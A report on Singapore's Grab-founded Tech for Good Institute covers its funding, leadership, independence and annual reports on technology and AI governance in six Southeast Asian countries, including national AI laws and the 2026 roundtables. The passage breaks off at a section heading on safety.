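# The Tech for Good Institute and its research on technology and AI policy in Southeast Asia

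## Who founded, funds and runs the Institute

The Tech for Good Institute (TFGI) is a nonprofit think tank in Singapore that studies how Southeast Asian governments regulate digital technology, with a growing share of its work on artificial intelligence (AI). Grab, a Singapore company that sells rides, food delivery, payments and loans through one app, founded the Institute in October 2021. The Institute publishes reports, holds closed meetings with officials, companies and researchers, and makes recommendations to governments. It has no official powers, so its reports matter only as far as regulators trust them, and those regulators also oversee Grab.

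### The region and its two common instruments

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the region's intergovernmental body, with eleven member states since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. It works by consensus and has no regulator that could impose digital rules on its members, so a common policy exists only where the governments agree on one and carry it out at home.

Most of the Institute's research covers Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. These countries are called the SEA-6, which Grab (2021) defined as the region's six biggest economies when it announced the Institute. The group excludes Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, so the Institute's findings about "Southeast Asia" are usually about the SEA-6.

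ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. The guide is soft law, so organisations face no legal penalty for ignoring it. It sets out seven principles for organisations that build or use AI, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and practical steps such as deciding how much human involvement a decision needs.

The ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) is a treaty that member states signed in Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that began in September 2023. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding digital economy agreement, with common rules on digital trade, cross-border data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. It will replace a 2019 ASEAN agreement on electronic commerce. As of December 2026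 it is not yet in force. Both Cepeda (2026) and Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, report that it will take effect 180 days after signing, which would be mid-May 2027. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told reporters that countries ready for a particular initiative can go ahead and let the others join later.

The Institute was considering the treaty well before the signing. *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia-6*, the March 2025 edition of its annual report, set out to find areas where the six governments could make their rules interoperable, meaning able to work together without being identical. The Institute expected the negotiations to conclude that year.

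### The launch

Grab announced the Institute on 4 October 2021 at an event in Singapore, with Josephine Teo, then the country's Minister for Communications and Information, as guest of honour. According to Grab, the pandemic had added more than 100 million new users of digital platforms in the SEA-6, and the region needed to narrow its digital divide, protect informal workers better and improve data privacy. The Institute would give governments and companies a place to study such problems together. The Tech for Good Institute's *Join us on Day 1* (2021) describes plans for forums, research, and programmes to build skills in technology policy among officials and companies. In its first year, the Institute would focus on the "platform economy", meaning buying, selling and working through digital platforms.

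Teo (2021), *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, is the best outside source on how the Singapore government saw the new Institute. Teo called it "Grab's Tech for Good Institute" and described its founding as a public commitment by the company to "do good, as much as to do well", treating it as corporate responsibility. She also raised a subject awkward for her hosts. Delivery workers who get most of their jobs through platforms are, she said, "for all intents and purposes, just like employees", yet they lacked compensation for injuries at work, union representation and employers' contributions to the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. She worried that they would struggle to afford housing, healthcare and eventually retirement, and said the manpower ministry was studying the matter.

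The Institute launched before it was registered as a company. ACRA Watch's *TECH FOR GOOD INSTITUTE LIMITED*, an unofficial copy of data from Singapore's company register, gives 28 October 2021 as the registration date. By then the Institute had been in the news for more than three weeks and had published a report.

### The first study

That report was *The Platform Economy: Southeast Asia's Digital Growth Catalyst*, with the consultancy Bain & Company as lead research partner. It covers online-to-offline platforms, where customers go online to order physical services such as rides and meal deliveries, which is Grab's own line of business.

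The Tech for Good Institute's *Platform Economy Summary Report* (2022), an Indonesian-language digest, lists four sources of evidence: Bain's analysis, interviews with experts and industry figures, Grab's own data, and surveys of consumers and small firms in the six countries. Bain surveyed consumers in 2020 and small firms in 2021, according to a summary deck by the Tech for Good Institute (2021).

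Grab published the main results with the launch. Southeast Asia had 310 million users of online-to-offline platforms, and 80 percent of internet users in the six countries had bought something on one in the previous year. Only a third of users had taken up three or more such services. Among small firms, over 80 percent called platforms critical to their future success, and 73 percent found selling through them more profitable than selling offline. Of the small firms that borrowed through digital lenders, 74 percent had earlier failed to get a loan from a bank or other lender. Online food delivery and e-commerce made up just 8 percent of retail sales in 2020, which the report's backers saw as room for growth.

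The results on small firms need the most care. According to a note in the Institute's deck, the firms surveyed for one measure, the share of small firms' sales that comes through platforms, were already platform users. The same firms probably gave the opinions on profit and future success. If so, those results exclude shopkeepers who had left a platform over its commissions or had never joined one. Similarly, the lending figure covers only people who already had a digital loan, and it doesn't show what the loan cost them or whether they could repay it.

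The Institute also acknowledged in the Indonesian digest that the report was a broad introduction, and left detailed discussion of the challenges in supporting the platform economy to later work. That is a reasonable way to plan research, but it meant that the Institute's first report on its founder's industry quantified the benefits and postponed the difficulties. Teo described one of those difficulties in a speech on the morning the report was released.

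Sources differ on whose report *The Platform Economy* (2021) was. Its disclaimer names the Tech for Good Institute as the producer, while according to a Singapore government page, the Institute commissioned it. The Institute's own launch page describes the report as led by Grab, together with Bain and the World Economic Forum, and the Asian Development Bank's library entry lists it as a report from Grab and Bain. The last two accounts fit the dates better, since Bain ran its surveys in 2020 and 2021 and the Institute did not exist as a company until late October 2021.

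The Institute's page for *The Platform Economy* (2021) lists many other contributors, including companies such as Ant Group, Microsoft, PayPal, Stripe and Singtel, and government ministries from Malaysia, Vietnam and Singapore. The Singapore ministry was Teo's. The study therefore drew on more than one company's view of the market, but the page lists no drivers' associations, unions or consumer groups.

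On 14 October 2021, ten days after the launch, Mastercard (2021) announced a partnership with Grab to train informal workers and small businesses on Grab's platform. The announcement cited the Institute's report in support.

### The money

Grab provided the seed funding, according to the Asian Development Bank's online profile, *Tech for Good Institute*. Mastercard was also involved from the beginning. One of its executives said in Grab's launch announcement that the company was "delighted to contribute to the development of the Institute", without specifying how, and a second Mastercard executive joined the advisory board. *Ilaria Chan*, an undated biography of the Institute's chairperson from the Stanford Center at Peking University, describes the Institute as a think tank "by Grab & Mastercard". Other companies have backed single projects. The payments company Ant International supported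 the Institute's *Leveraging Digital Platforms for Public Benefit* (2024).

The Institute's main public statement on the influence of this money is one sentence in the acknowledgments of the March 2025 report. After thanking Grab for supporting its mission, the Institute adds, "Funders do not determine research findings nor the insights and recommendations of research." This assurance does not cover who chooses the topics or whether a funder sees drafts before publication. In the same report, the Institute invites further support, "financial or in-kind", from organisations and individuals.

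The Institute's funding changed in late 2025, when the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, the payment company's philanthropic arm, announced a partnership with the Institute and Grab. The Tech for Good Institute (2025) dates the announcement to 24 October, but Mastercard's press release is dated 5 November. The Center supports the Institute's "core operations and research agenda", and Grab continues to supply in-kind resources, infrastructure and other support. Neither company explained whether Grab still gives cash.

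Core support is worth more to a think tank than a grant for one report, because it pays for salaries and leaves the staff some freedom over what to study. The think tank also has more to lose if the supporter withdraws. Mastercard (2025) said it hopes the research will provide evidence to guide the Center's programmes for wider use of digital financial services, especially among small businesses that banks serve poorly. Possible topics included alternative ways to score a borrower's credit and the effect of digital services on businesses led by women. These subjects are worthwhile, but they are also close to what Mastercard and Grab sell.

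None of the sources used here gives an amount for either company's support. The two announcements of the 2025 partnership omit the sum and the duration. *Our Impact*, which introduces the Institute's annual reviews of its activities, contains no financial figures, and ACRA Watch reproduces the Institute's company registration details but not its accounts. These sources therefore do not show whether Mastercard now pays for most of the Institute or a small part of it.

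### The people in charge

Ming Tan was the Institute's founding executive director. Before that, she was managing director of IPOS International, part of Singapore's intellectual property office, and had earlier worked for COMO Group, a Singaporean lifestyle business. She is now a senior fellow at the Institute and holds a similar post at the National University of Singapore.

Arifah Sharifuddin leads the Institute as Institute Director. She came from the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency, where she headed digital tourism and led DE Rantau, Malaysia's programme for digital nomads, according to her M360 conference biography, *Arifah Sharifuddin*. The biography doesn't say when she was appointed, but she was in the post by 24 October 2025, when the Institute identified her in a photograph from the Mastercard announcement.

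Citra Nasruddin, the programme director, leads research on digital economies and previously worked in Indonesia's public sector, according to ADB's *Citra Nasruddin*. Keith Detros, the programme manager, specialises in cyber resilience and the digital economy and has almost a decade of experience in government affairs and policy research, according to ADB's *Keith Detros*. None of the four biographies mentions a previous job at Grab.

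The Tech for Good Institute's *Factsheets* of October 2021 and May 2022 list three board members. Ilaria Chan chaired the board while serving as Grab's group adviser for technology and social impact. Phillip Lee was lead independent director at CDL Holdings, and Keith Magnus was Asia chairman of the investment bank Evercore. The board's duties include general and financial supervision of the Institute. The 2022 factsheet describes the members as elected but doesn't specify who elects them. ACRA Watch counts eight officers in the company's current record, so the board may have grown since 2022, although in Singapore a company's officers can include its secretary as well as its directors.

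Chan still held both positions four years after the launch. A photo caption in Mastercard's November 2025 release lists her as chairperson of the Institute and group adviser at Grab. Her connection to Grab predates the Institute. She worked in the company's corporate finance before becoming an adviser, and according to the Stanford Center at Peking University, she helped with a fundraising round that was the largest in Southeast Asia's history.

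The Institute's advisory board offers expertise but does not govern. It had eight members at the launch and nine by May 2022. Its members included Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures; Lim Siong Guan, a professor of public policy and adviser to GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund; Bambang Susantono, who moved from the Asian Development Bank to head the authority building Indonesia's new capital; and Timothy Murphy of Mastercard. Grab called them all "independent advisors", which overstates Murphy's independence.

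### How independent is it?

At its launch, the Institute described itself as a "non-profit and independent" think tank. The 2022 factsheet describes it as a nonprofit founded by Grab, and the March 2025 report calls it a "non-profit organisation". Neither description includes the word "independent", though this may just be an editing choice. Grab's chief operating officer, Alex Hungate, still referred to "rigorous, independent research" in 2025.

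There is clear reason to doubt the Institute's independence. Grab offers transport, delivery, payments, lending and insurance across the six countries the Institute mainly studies, and rules on platforms or data flows directly affect its costs. It founded the Institute and continues to provide its infrastructure, and a Grab adviser has chaired the board. The second large funder is a payments company with a declared interest in the spread of digital finance. The funders can benefit without anyone altering a finding, because the choice of research questions can favour them. A survey of what small firms gain from platforms will usually please a platform company more than a study of what its drivers earn after fuel and repairs, even when the researchers do both honestly.

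However, the Institute is open about its ties to Grab. It names Grab as founder in its factsheets and thanks it in the report. In 2022 two of its three directors had no declared post at Grab, and its advisers included the chairman of Sea Indonesia, part of an internet group with its own delivery and payments businesses. His presence is some check on Grab's influence, though hardly on the industry's. Local experts from outside Grab, at bodies such as the University of the Philippines Law Center and Malaysia's Institute of Strategic and International Studies, wrote the country chapters of the March 2025 report. The Institute's *Our Network* lists universities and policy institutes as members, alongside trade associations that lobby for technology companies.

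The use of outside authors is a better reason to trust the papers than the disclaimer is. Readers can check a Philippine legal scholar's description of a Philippine rule against the published text, and Grab's money makes little difference to whether the description is right. They cannot do the same with a recommendation that governments prefer light rules for platforms or freer movement of data. On those questions, the Institute's view is worth considering because it is well informed, but it is also close to the industry, and a regulator would want a second opinion from someone whom neither Grab nor Mastercard supports.

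## The annual report on technology governance

The Institute's main publication is *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia-6*, a yearly account of who regulates digital technology in the SEA-6, what rules they have adopted and how they apply them. The first edition came out in January 2024, the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026. The first barely covers AI, but it is a main subject of the other two.

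### Three editions

The first edition, the Tech for Good Institute's *Spotlight on Southeast Asia* (2024), is a directory of the bodies that oversaw the digital economy in 2023. Their number ranges from six each in Indonesia and Vietnam to thirteen in Singapore, using definitions from a study by the Australian National University's Tech Policy Design Centre. The Institute noticed that older regulators were taking on new work, as trade ministries and central banks had with e-commerce, while governments were also creating specialist agencies for data protection and cybersecurity. Because more agencies needed more coordination, it suggested light arrangements such as a multi-agency steering committee. It advised countries to cooperate "without necessarily aiming for complete harmonisation".

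The March 2025 edition still covers who regulates, but it also covers which policy areas governments prioritised in 2024 and how they govern. It includes tools short of legislation, such as guidelines and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which firms test a product under temporary or relaxed rules. The Institute replaced "regulation" in the title with "governance" because of this wider scope. The three policy areas in the edition are AI; cybersecurity and data protection; and "safety and trust", which mostly means scams, online harms and consumer protection.

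The third edition covers 2025. It was launched in Bangkok on 19 March 2026, according to Thailand4's *NXPO and TFGI Launch Regional Report, Shaping Thailand's Frontier Tech Governance Agenda* (2026). The edition again pairs policy priorities with changes in how governments work, and it gives more space to digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, infrastructure and technology it depends on.

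### How the Institute compiles it

The regional chapters are desk research based on laws, ministry announcements and other organisations' surveys. Local experts write the country chapters. Eight outside contributors, at least one from each country, took part in the March 2025 edition, and several also write for the Institute between editions. The Institute's *Tech Governance in SEA* page, which collects this work, lists a series of country articles for each year since 2024. The Indonesian chapter of the March 2025 edition has the same title as the 2024 series, so the chapters are probably based on these articles.

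Some of the experts work for the governments they write about. The Thai contributor, Anont Tanaset, is at the state office for higher education, science and innovation policy. The Vietnamese contributor, Nguyen Minh Thao, is at a research institute under the Ministry of Finance. People in such posts know how a decree came about, but they are unlikely to be its harshest critics. Nguyen (2026), in *Governance Meets Reality*, lists many new Vietnamese laws and their stated aims, and leaves the difficulties of coordination and capacity to the final paragraph. Contributors also change, so a shift in tone may reflect the writer more than the country. Three different experts have covered the Philippines since 2024.

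The report mostly compiles existing information. Its regional tables list laws, agencies and sandboxes by country, and most of the figures in its AI chapter come from other sources. One exception is the Institute's own earlier count of sandboxes, which found that over 40 percent of those in the region between 2016 and 2023 were for financial services. The tables show which laws governments have passed, but rarely whether those laws had any effect.

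The report also contains minor compilation errors. In the March 2025 edition, a table dates Malaysia's previous framework for financial sandboxes to 2015, while the text below dates it to 2016. The Institute asks readers to report errors and omissions, and it is safer to check a particular date or provision in the original source before relying on it.

The report also leaves out five of ASEAN's eleven members, while the Brookings Institution and AI Safety Asia covered eleven countries in their August 2025 report on the region. The narrower scope allows longer country chapters, but it fits poorly with the Institute's argument that governments need clear rules at home before regional alignment can work. If that is right, the hardest cases are probably among the smaller and poorer states that the report omits.

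### What the last two editions found about AI

In the March 2025 edition, the Institute found that none of the six countries had legally binding AI regulation, only guidance. In 2024 Singapore published a framework for generative AI, Malaysia issued national guidelines on AI ethics, Thailand produced guidelines for executives and organisations, and the Philippines updated its AI strategy.

The use of AI was outpacing its governance. According to survey figures in the edition, 72 percent of employees in the five countries other than Singapore had used generative AI, but only half of the employees surveyed thought their managers knew. Companies were adopting AI more slowly than their staff. The consultancy Kearney found that half of businesses were piloting it and only 15 percent were using it on a larger scale.

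The Institute favors soft law because, it argues, legislation takes a long time to write and even longer to amend. Guidelines and sandboxes let officials watch a technology in use and talk to the firms behind it before they set binding rules. This is a sensible argument for technology that changes quickly, but nobody can enforce a voluntary guideline against a company that ignores it.

In the 2026 edition, the Tech for Good Institute reports that governments moved in 2025 from writing policy to carrying it out, with stronger enforcement agencies, clearer compliance deadlines and better-defined penalties. It also found that governments increasingly treat AI as "critical national infrastructure" and are investing in supercomputing centres, data infrastructure and "sovereign" cloud platforms, which are computing services under national control.

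The second finding is well supported. The Tech for Good Institute's June 2026 press release, *Southeast Asia's New Phase of Digital Governance*, cites Malaysia's proposed budget of 2 billion ringgit for a sovereign AI cloud. Thailand has its own language model, ThaiLLM, trained on more than 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) of Thai text. Vietnam has made its science ministry responsible for national AI infrastructure.

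The Institute's summary and press release describe new powers and institutions, but give no count of investigations, penalties or orders. Both documents are stronger evidence that governments are preparing to enforce their rules than that they are already enforcing them. A law can take effect, with an agency and a schedule of fines, before anyone investigates a company.

The Institute sees the tension between sovereignty and interoperability as the main difficulty ahead. If each of the six governments required companies to keep citizens' data on servers at home, each would gain control, but a company serving all six markets would have to run six systems when one might have been enough. The Institute accepts that these policies "reflect legitimate national priorities" but warns that they may complicate business across borders. Both points are fair, but the costs and benefits fall on different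 people. A regional company such as Grab pays for the duplication, while a local data-centre operator may profit from it.

### The three stages

The Tech for Good Institute's *From Framework to Implementation* (2026) is an infographic that follows selected rules from 2024 to mid-2026. The institute's companion page, *Infographic* (2026), defines three stages. At the framework stage, a government sets a policy direction and proposes rules. At formalisation, it adopts laws and assigns responsibility to specific bodies. At implementation, it applies the rules and updates them as needed.

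Malaysia's parliament passed the Online Safety Bill in 2024. It received royal assent and became law in 2025, then came into force in 2026 with four subsidiary regulations. Indonesia's data protection law took full effect in 2024 and requires a dedicated authority, but ministries were still discussing the regulation to create that authority in 2025, and it remained a draft in mid-2026. The Institute expected the government to finish it by the end of the year.

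The infographic covers only one subject per country: AI in Vietnam and Singapore, cloud security in Thailand, the data protection authority in Indonesia, online sales in the Philippines and online safety in Malaysia. Readers therefore can't use it to compare all six countries on any subject. Singapore's entry contains no AI law, only two model frameworks and a pilot scheme for testing AI applications, so "implementation" means something different there than in Vietnam. The Institute describes the infographic as a set of examples and doesn't claim that it is exhaustive. Because the Institute chose the examples, they can illustrate the argument but can't prove a regional trend.

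### Indonesia, Vietnam and a forecast that missed

In the March 2025 edition, the Institute noted that no country had binding AI rules but wrote that this "may change in 2025" and singled out Indonesia. It expected a ministerial or presidential decree there that year with legally binding compliance measures. In the Indonesian chapter, Hafiz Noer and Irfan Dwi Putra of the Center for Digital Society also raised the possibility of sanctions for companies that did not comply.

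Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, according to both the Tech for Good Institute's *Vietnam's AI Strategy* and Vietnam Investment Review's *Human-centred governance seen as key to AI development* (2025). The Institute calls it Southeast Asia's first standalone AI law. The law, Law 134/2025/QH15, came into force on 1 March 2026, and decree 142/2026 sets out detailed provisions for implementing it.

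As Nguyen describes it, the law sorts AI systems by risk. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and make AI-generated content clearly identifiable. Humans must keep meaningful oversight of decisions with significant social or economic effects. The government also offers strong incentives for AI research and commercialisation, so the law is partly industrial policy.

The number of risk levels in the law is less certain. The Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia* (2026), a summary of a workshop in July, describes a "four-tier risk classification system". Nguyen, writing for the Institute a few weeks later, mentions risk levels without giving a number. A workshop summary is a weak source on a point of law, so a company that needs to know its category would do better to check the law and the decree.

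The Institute's 2026 infographic traces the law to 2024, when Vietnam included a chapter on AI in a draft law on the digital technology industry. The regional table of AI developments in the March 2025 edition omits that draft. Its entry for Vietnam lists a directive on training skilled workers and a strategy for AI applications. The Institute apparently recognized the draft's importance only in hindsight, although the table was meant to help readers anticipate developments.

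Noer and Putra (2026) reported in July, in *Consolidation Without Completion*, that Indonesia was still drafting two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. Both were waiting on talks between ministries and consultations with outside groups, partly because some provisions covered areas that other ministries already regulate. Noer and Putra expected both regulations by the end of 2026 if there were no further delays.

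According to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), the deputy communications minister, Nezar Patria, said in September that the government had limited the roadmap to five years because a ten-year policy would be too slow to change. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) shows that the government was still preparing both documents on 31 October. For now, it relies on its existing laws on electronic transactions and personal data.

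The rules may also be less strict than the 2025 forecast implied. The roadmap is largely a plan for using AI. *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026) describes a regulation that guides ministries and regional governments in adopting AI from 2026 to 2029, especially in the president's priority programmes, which include free meals. The ethics draft would classify AI systems by risk, as the European Union's AI Act does, but Noer and Putra say it relies more on self-assessment and voluntary compliance than on penalties.

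They defend that choice by arguing that a strict law might be impossible to enforce, because Indonesia's regulators are still building the capacity to oversee AI and cannot easily reach the foreign companies that supply much of the technology. This is far from the "robust, legally binding" framework they anticipated in March 2025. They acknowledge the delay, and the Institute deserves credit for publishing their account of it.

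The Indonesian chapter made a second forecast that proved too early, expecting the detailed regulation under the data protection law in 2025. In August 2026, *Governance Meets Reality* (Suleiman, 2026) reported that the rules were still late. A report built from official announcements tends to repeat ministries' timetables, which are usually optimistic. The Institute's descriptions of rules already in force therefore deserve more trust than its forecasts.

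The table below sets out where AI rules stand. The dates differ, and the Thai entry is the oldest.

| Country | Where AI rules stand | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and AI ethics, still in preparation | October 2026 | Antara News |
| Malaysia | AI governance bill in drafting; national ethics guidelines since 2024 | July 2026 | Tech for Good Institute |
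| Philippines | National AI governance framework; strategy updated in 2024 | July 2026 | Tech for Good Institute |
| Singapore | Model frameworks for generative AI (2024) and for agentic AI, which can plan and act by itself (2026) | July 2026 | Tech for Good Institute |
| Thailand | Guidelines for executives and organisations, issued in 2024 | March 2025 | Tech for Good Institute |
| Vietnam | AI law in force since 1 March 2026, with an implementing decree | August 2026 | Nguyen |

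### Borrowed scores

The March 2025 edition also ranks the six countries by how ready their governments are for AI. The scores come from the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy. Singapore scored 82.25, second in the world behind the United States, followed by Malaysia (71.40), Thailand (66.17), Indonesia (65.85), Vietnam (61.42) and the Philippines (58.51). All six were above the global average.

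The Philippine outlet Newsbytes.PH didn't mention Oxford Insights in its article *PH lags behind SE Asian neighbors in AI readiness*. It wrote that a new report by the Institute "has found the country trailing its Southeast Asian neighbors in overall AI readiness". A reader who had already seen the Oxford ranking could easily mistake the Institute's report for a second study with the same result. The article also presented an index of government readiness as a measure of the whole country's readiness.

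The Institute did nothing wrong in print. But organisations that gather other people's figures and present them at public events often get the credit for them, so it would help if the Institute's speakers and press material named the original source every time. Press coverage of the ranking shows that the Institute can draw attention to a figure, but it isn't evidence that the Institute produced one.

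### Rules for platforms

The report comes closest to the business of its founder, Grab, when it discusses platform regulation. The first edition notes that transport regulators had taken on ride-hailing, Grab's original business. Yet none of its six country lists includes a transport regulator, although the lists for Malaysia and Singapore include health authorities. The Australian study behind the directory may explain the omission.

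The March 2025 edition has much more on platforms, mostly under consumer protection. It describes Thailand's registration requirement for digital platforms, the Philippine rule that online marketplaces must check their merchants, and Malaysia's licensing of social media and messaging services. The Indonesian chapter also covers European-style competition rules that the government was considering. The 2026 edition describes mandatory licensing for large platforms and duties to take down content quickly, which the Institute treats as part of the move to enforcement.

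The sharpest conflict with Grab's interests appears in an article that accompanies the annual report. Suleiman writes that a 2026 presidential regulation in Indonesia reportedly lowers the cap on ride-hailing commissions from 20 percent to 8 percent. He cautions that the official text had not appeared in the government's legal databases, so it was unclear how the cap would apply to different business models or whether platforms could still charge other fees. A separate trade regulation brought ride-hailing platforms under the e-commerce rules.

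Suleiman takes no side on the cap. He calls Indonesia's ride-hailing rules "more driver-friendly" and attributes the country's approach to bargaining among the government, platforms, workers and merchants. Nothing in the article suggests that Grab shaped it. But the article doesn't mention Grab, so a reader who arrives through a search engine would not learn that the Institute was founded by Grab, which runs a ride-hailing business. The standard note at the end separates the author's views from the Institute's, and it should also disclose Grab's interest.

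Across the three editions, the Institute mostly describes individual platform rules without supporting or opposing them. But it does want governments to try flexible tools before binding laws, talk regularly with companies, and make national rules that work together across borders. Many officials in the region would agree with this approach, and ASEAN's AI guide is voluntary. The approach also suits a company that operates in six countries.

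## The 2026 roundtables and the recommendations on AI

Between March and June 2026, the Institute held a closed meeting in each of the SEA-6 countries to launch the third edition of its annual report. A local partner co-hosted each meeting, the Institute's staff presented the regional findings, and officials, companies and researchers discussed what their country should do. The Institute then published a summary or press release for each meeting, which names participants but rarely attributes opinions to individuals.

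The Institute had used roundtables before. Its 2023 study of "tech for good" drew on six roundtables with over 130 participants, and its *Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* summarises a Singapore meeting from 2025. Others in the region also hold roundtables. AI Safety Asia held six for its study of eleven countries, according to Brookings' *AI safety governance the Southeast Asian way*.

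| Date (2026) | City | Local partner |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Bangkok | NXPO, the Thai government's office for higher education, science and innovation policy |
| 25 March | Singapore | Centre for Digital Law at Singapore Management University (SMU) |
| 9 April | Hanoi | Academy of Policy and Development, a public university under Vietnam's finance ministry |
| 12 May | Jakarta | Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia (ERIA) |
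| 21 May | Manila | Rizalino S. Navarro Center for Competitiveness at the Asian Institute of Management |
| 11 June | Kuala Lumpur | Social and Economic Research Initiative (SERI), a Malaysian research group |

### Singapore's case for voluntary rules

Singapore has no general AI law. The government relies on mostly voluntary tools, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia* (2026). Model frameworks describe responsible use and who should be accountable for what. AI Verify, a testing toolkit, lets a company check its own system and show the results to customers. Technical standards and training help other organisations do the same.

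The summary gives three arguments for this approach: legislation is slow, the scope of an AI law is difficult to define, and the law can easily reach too far. The Institute also says that a law gives everyone a reference point, shows political commitment and helps agencies coordinate. It still recommends "adaptive legislation" for the region as a whole, supported by standards and training.

Voluntary testing has the same weakness as other soft law, since a company that expects its system to fail has little reason to have it tested. The approach should work best where large buyers, such as banks or ministries, refuse to buy a system without test results. The Institute also observes that countries without an AI law fall back on data protection and cybersecurity laws not written for AI, which leaves companies uncertain. This drawback also applies to Singapore, which has no AI law.

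The Institute's emphasis was different in the past. After an event two years earlier, its *Governing AI in ASEAN* (2024) called voluntary frameworks a starting point and said that "robust and enforceable governance frameworks are becoming increasingly vital". The change may reflect different guests as much as a change in the Institute's views.

Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027, and the summary sets out three priorities for the year. The first is to help companies, especially small ones, adopt AI responsibly. The second is to run joint sandboxes and cross-border pilot projects so that governments can see whether regional frameworks work. The third is to give ASEAN a more coherent voice in global talks on AI. Members could start without full consensus, using accepted international standards and bringing in the other economies when they are ready.

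In June, Singapore announced its own plans. Josephine Teo, now Minister for Digital Development and Information, promised wider AI adoption among small firms, shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) adds that the country will try to align the region's approaches to AI governance. The plans overlap considerably with the roundtable, though cross-border data was not among its three priorities. But an official from Teo's ministry attended the roundtable, so the Institute may have got the ideas from the government.

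### Kuala Lumpur and Malaysia's AI bill

The Kuala Lumpur meeting was about Malaysia's first AI law, which was still being drafted. According to the Tech for Good Institute's *Shaping AI governance in Malaysia* (2026), participants broadly agreed that the bill should fill gaps in existing law and clarify who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life. Malaysia's laws on personal data, communications and cybercrime, along with its rules for particular industries, already cover many of the harms AI can cause. Speakers wanted any central AI body to build on the expertise of existing regulators. Some also warned that requirements designed for large platforms could be too burdensome for small firms.

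Malaysia already has systems for reporting cyberattacks, personal data breaches and some industry risks, and an AI law could add another. If a bank's chatbot revealed customers' account details, the bank might have to report the same event through several of them. But if a chatbot gave harmful advice without any leak or attack, none of the existing systems might cover it. Participants suggested that the bill define each body's responsibilities and how the bodies share information, so that companies report once and the government still learns about harms specific to AI.

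On 10 July, a month after the meeting, Malaysia's National AI Office published a consultation paper on the bill. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) summarises the proposals. The law would cover developers, who shape what a system can do, and deployers, who put it to use. It would apply to systems sold, built or used in Malaysia, with exemptions for personal use and national security.

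The paper bases its risk levels on four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty and breach of any written law. It proposes banning systems built or used with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without that intent would count as high-risk and need a risk assessment, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Systems with no foreseeable material harm would face lighter expectations.

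The fourth harm could make the high-risk category very large, because almost any business software might contribute to a breach of some law, even a minor one. The paper proposes weighing how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, which could exclude trivial cases, but much will depend on the drafting. Small firms hoping for proportionate rules would want this settled in the bill.

A new central AI authority would oversee safety, investigate incidents and help organisations comply, and it could delegate powers to existing industry regulators. Developers and deployers would have to report incidents, possibly including near misses, where a system could have caused harm but didn't. Aviation safety works similarly, with near-miss reports letting investigators find a fault before it causes a fatal accident.

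The bill is late. Gobind Singh Deo, the digital minister, told parliament in November 2025 that drafting was almost finished, according to The Star's *Bill to regulate AI risks nearly complete, says Gobind* (2025). By September 2026, he expected to table it no later than the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). The October estimate was "early next year", according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026).

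On 24 November he was still telling parliament what the bill would do. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reports that the bill's incident reporting would connect to existing expert channels "to avoid overlapping functions", in coordination with the ministries for health and for women, family and community development. The government was also considering mandatory responses to specific dangers, such as children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions.

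### The four recommendations and the three themes

The Institute made its broadest proposals on AI before the 2026 series began. The Tech for Good Institute's *Promoting Regional Cooperation for Responsible AI Deployment*, a policy brief from November 2025, makes four recommendations to the six governments:

- make national frameworks compatible, including how they classify risks, respond to incidents and check systems;
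- write guidelines with industry for sectors such as finance, healthcare and manufacturing;
- train AI workers jointly and certify them to a regional standard, since 85 percent of organisations reported difficulty finding AI talent;
- link the national AI offices through regular meetings, joint assessments and mutual recognition.

Mutual recognition would be the most valuable to companies and the hardest to achieve. It would mean, for example, that Vietnam accepted an assessment carried out in Singapore. The Institute says Vietnam has a binding law with four risk levels. Malaysia proposes three, and Singapore has no AI law that sorts systems by risk. The governments would first have to agree on which systems need an assessment. Regional certification looks easier, because employers can accept a certificate without a change in the law.

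After the roundtables, the Institute condensed the discussions into the themes of sovereignty, safety and skilling, which it describes as priorities that stakeholders identified across the series. Keith Detros and Duong Dinh, a programme associate, wrote an article on these themes.

The countries differ most on sovereignty. Participants in Bangkok defined it as the capacity to govern technology without necessarily owning it, according to Thailand4. Thailand cannot build every layer of AI itself, so they wanted it to set terms for foreign providers and avoid depending on any one of them. Malaysia is paying for a national cloud. The Tech for Good Institute's *Managing the digital resilience in the Philippines* (2026) reports that participants in Manila wanted policymakers to separate three ideas that people often confuse: where data sits, whether the law requires it to stay in the country,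 and which state controls it. These distinctions are useful because a country can store all its data at home and still depend on a foreign company to run the servers.

Skilling covers training and the risk of job losses. According to an International Monetary Fund working paper cited in the Manila summary, a third of occupations in the Philippines are highly exposed to AI. About 14 percent of the workforce hold jobs that AI is more likely to replace than assist, many of them in outsourced business services.

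### What "safety" means

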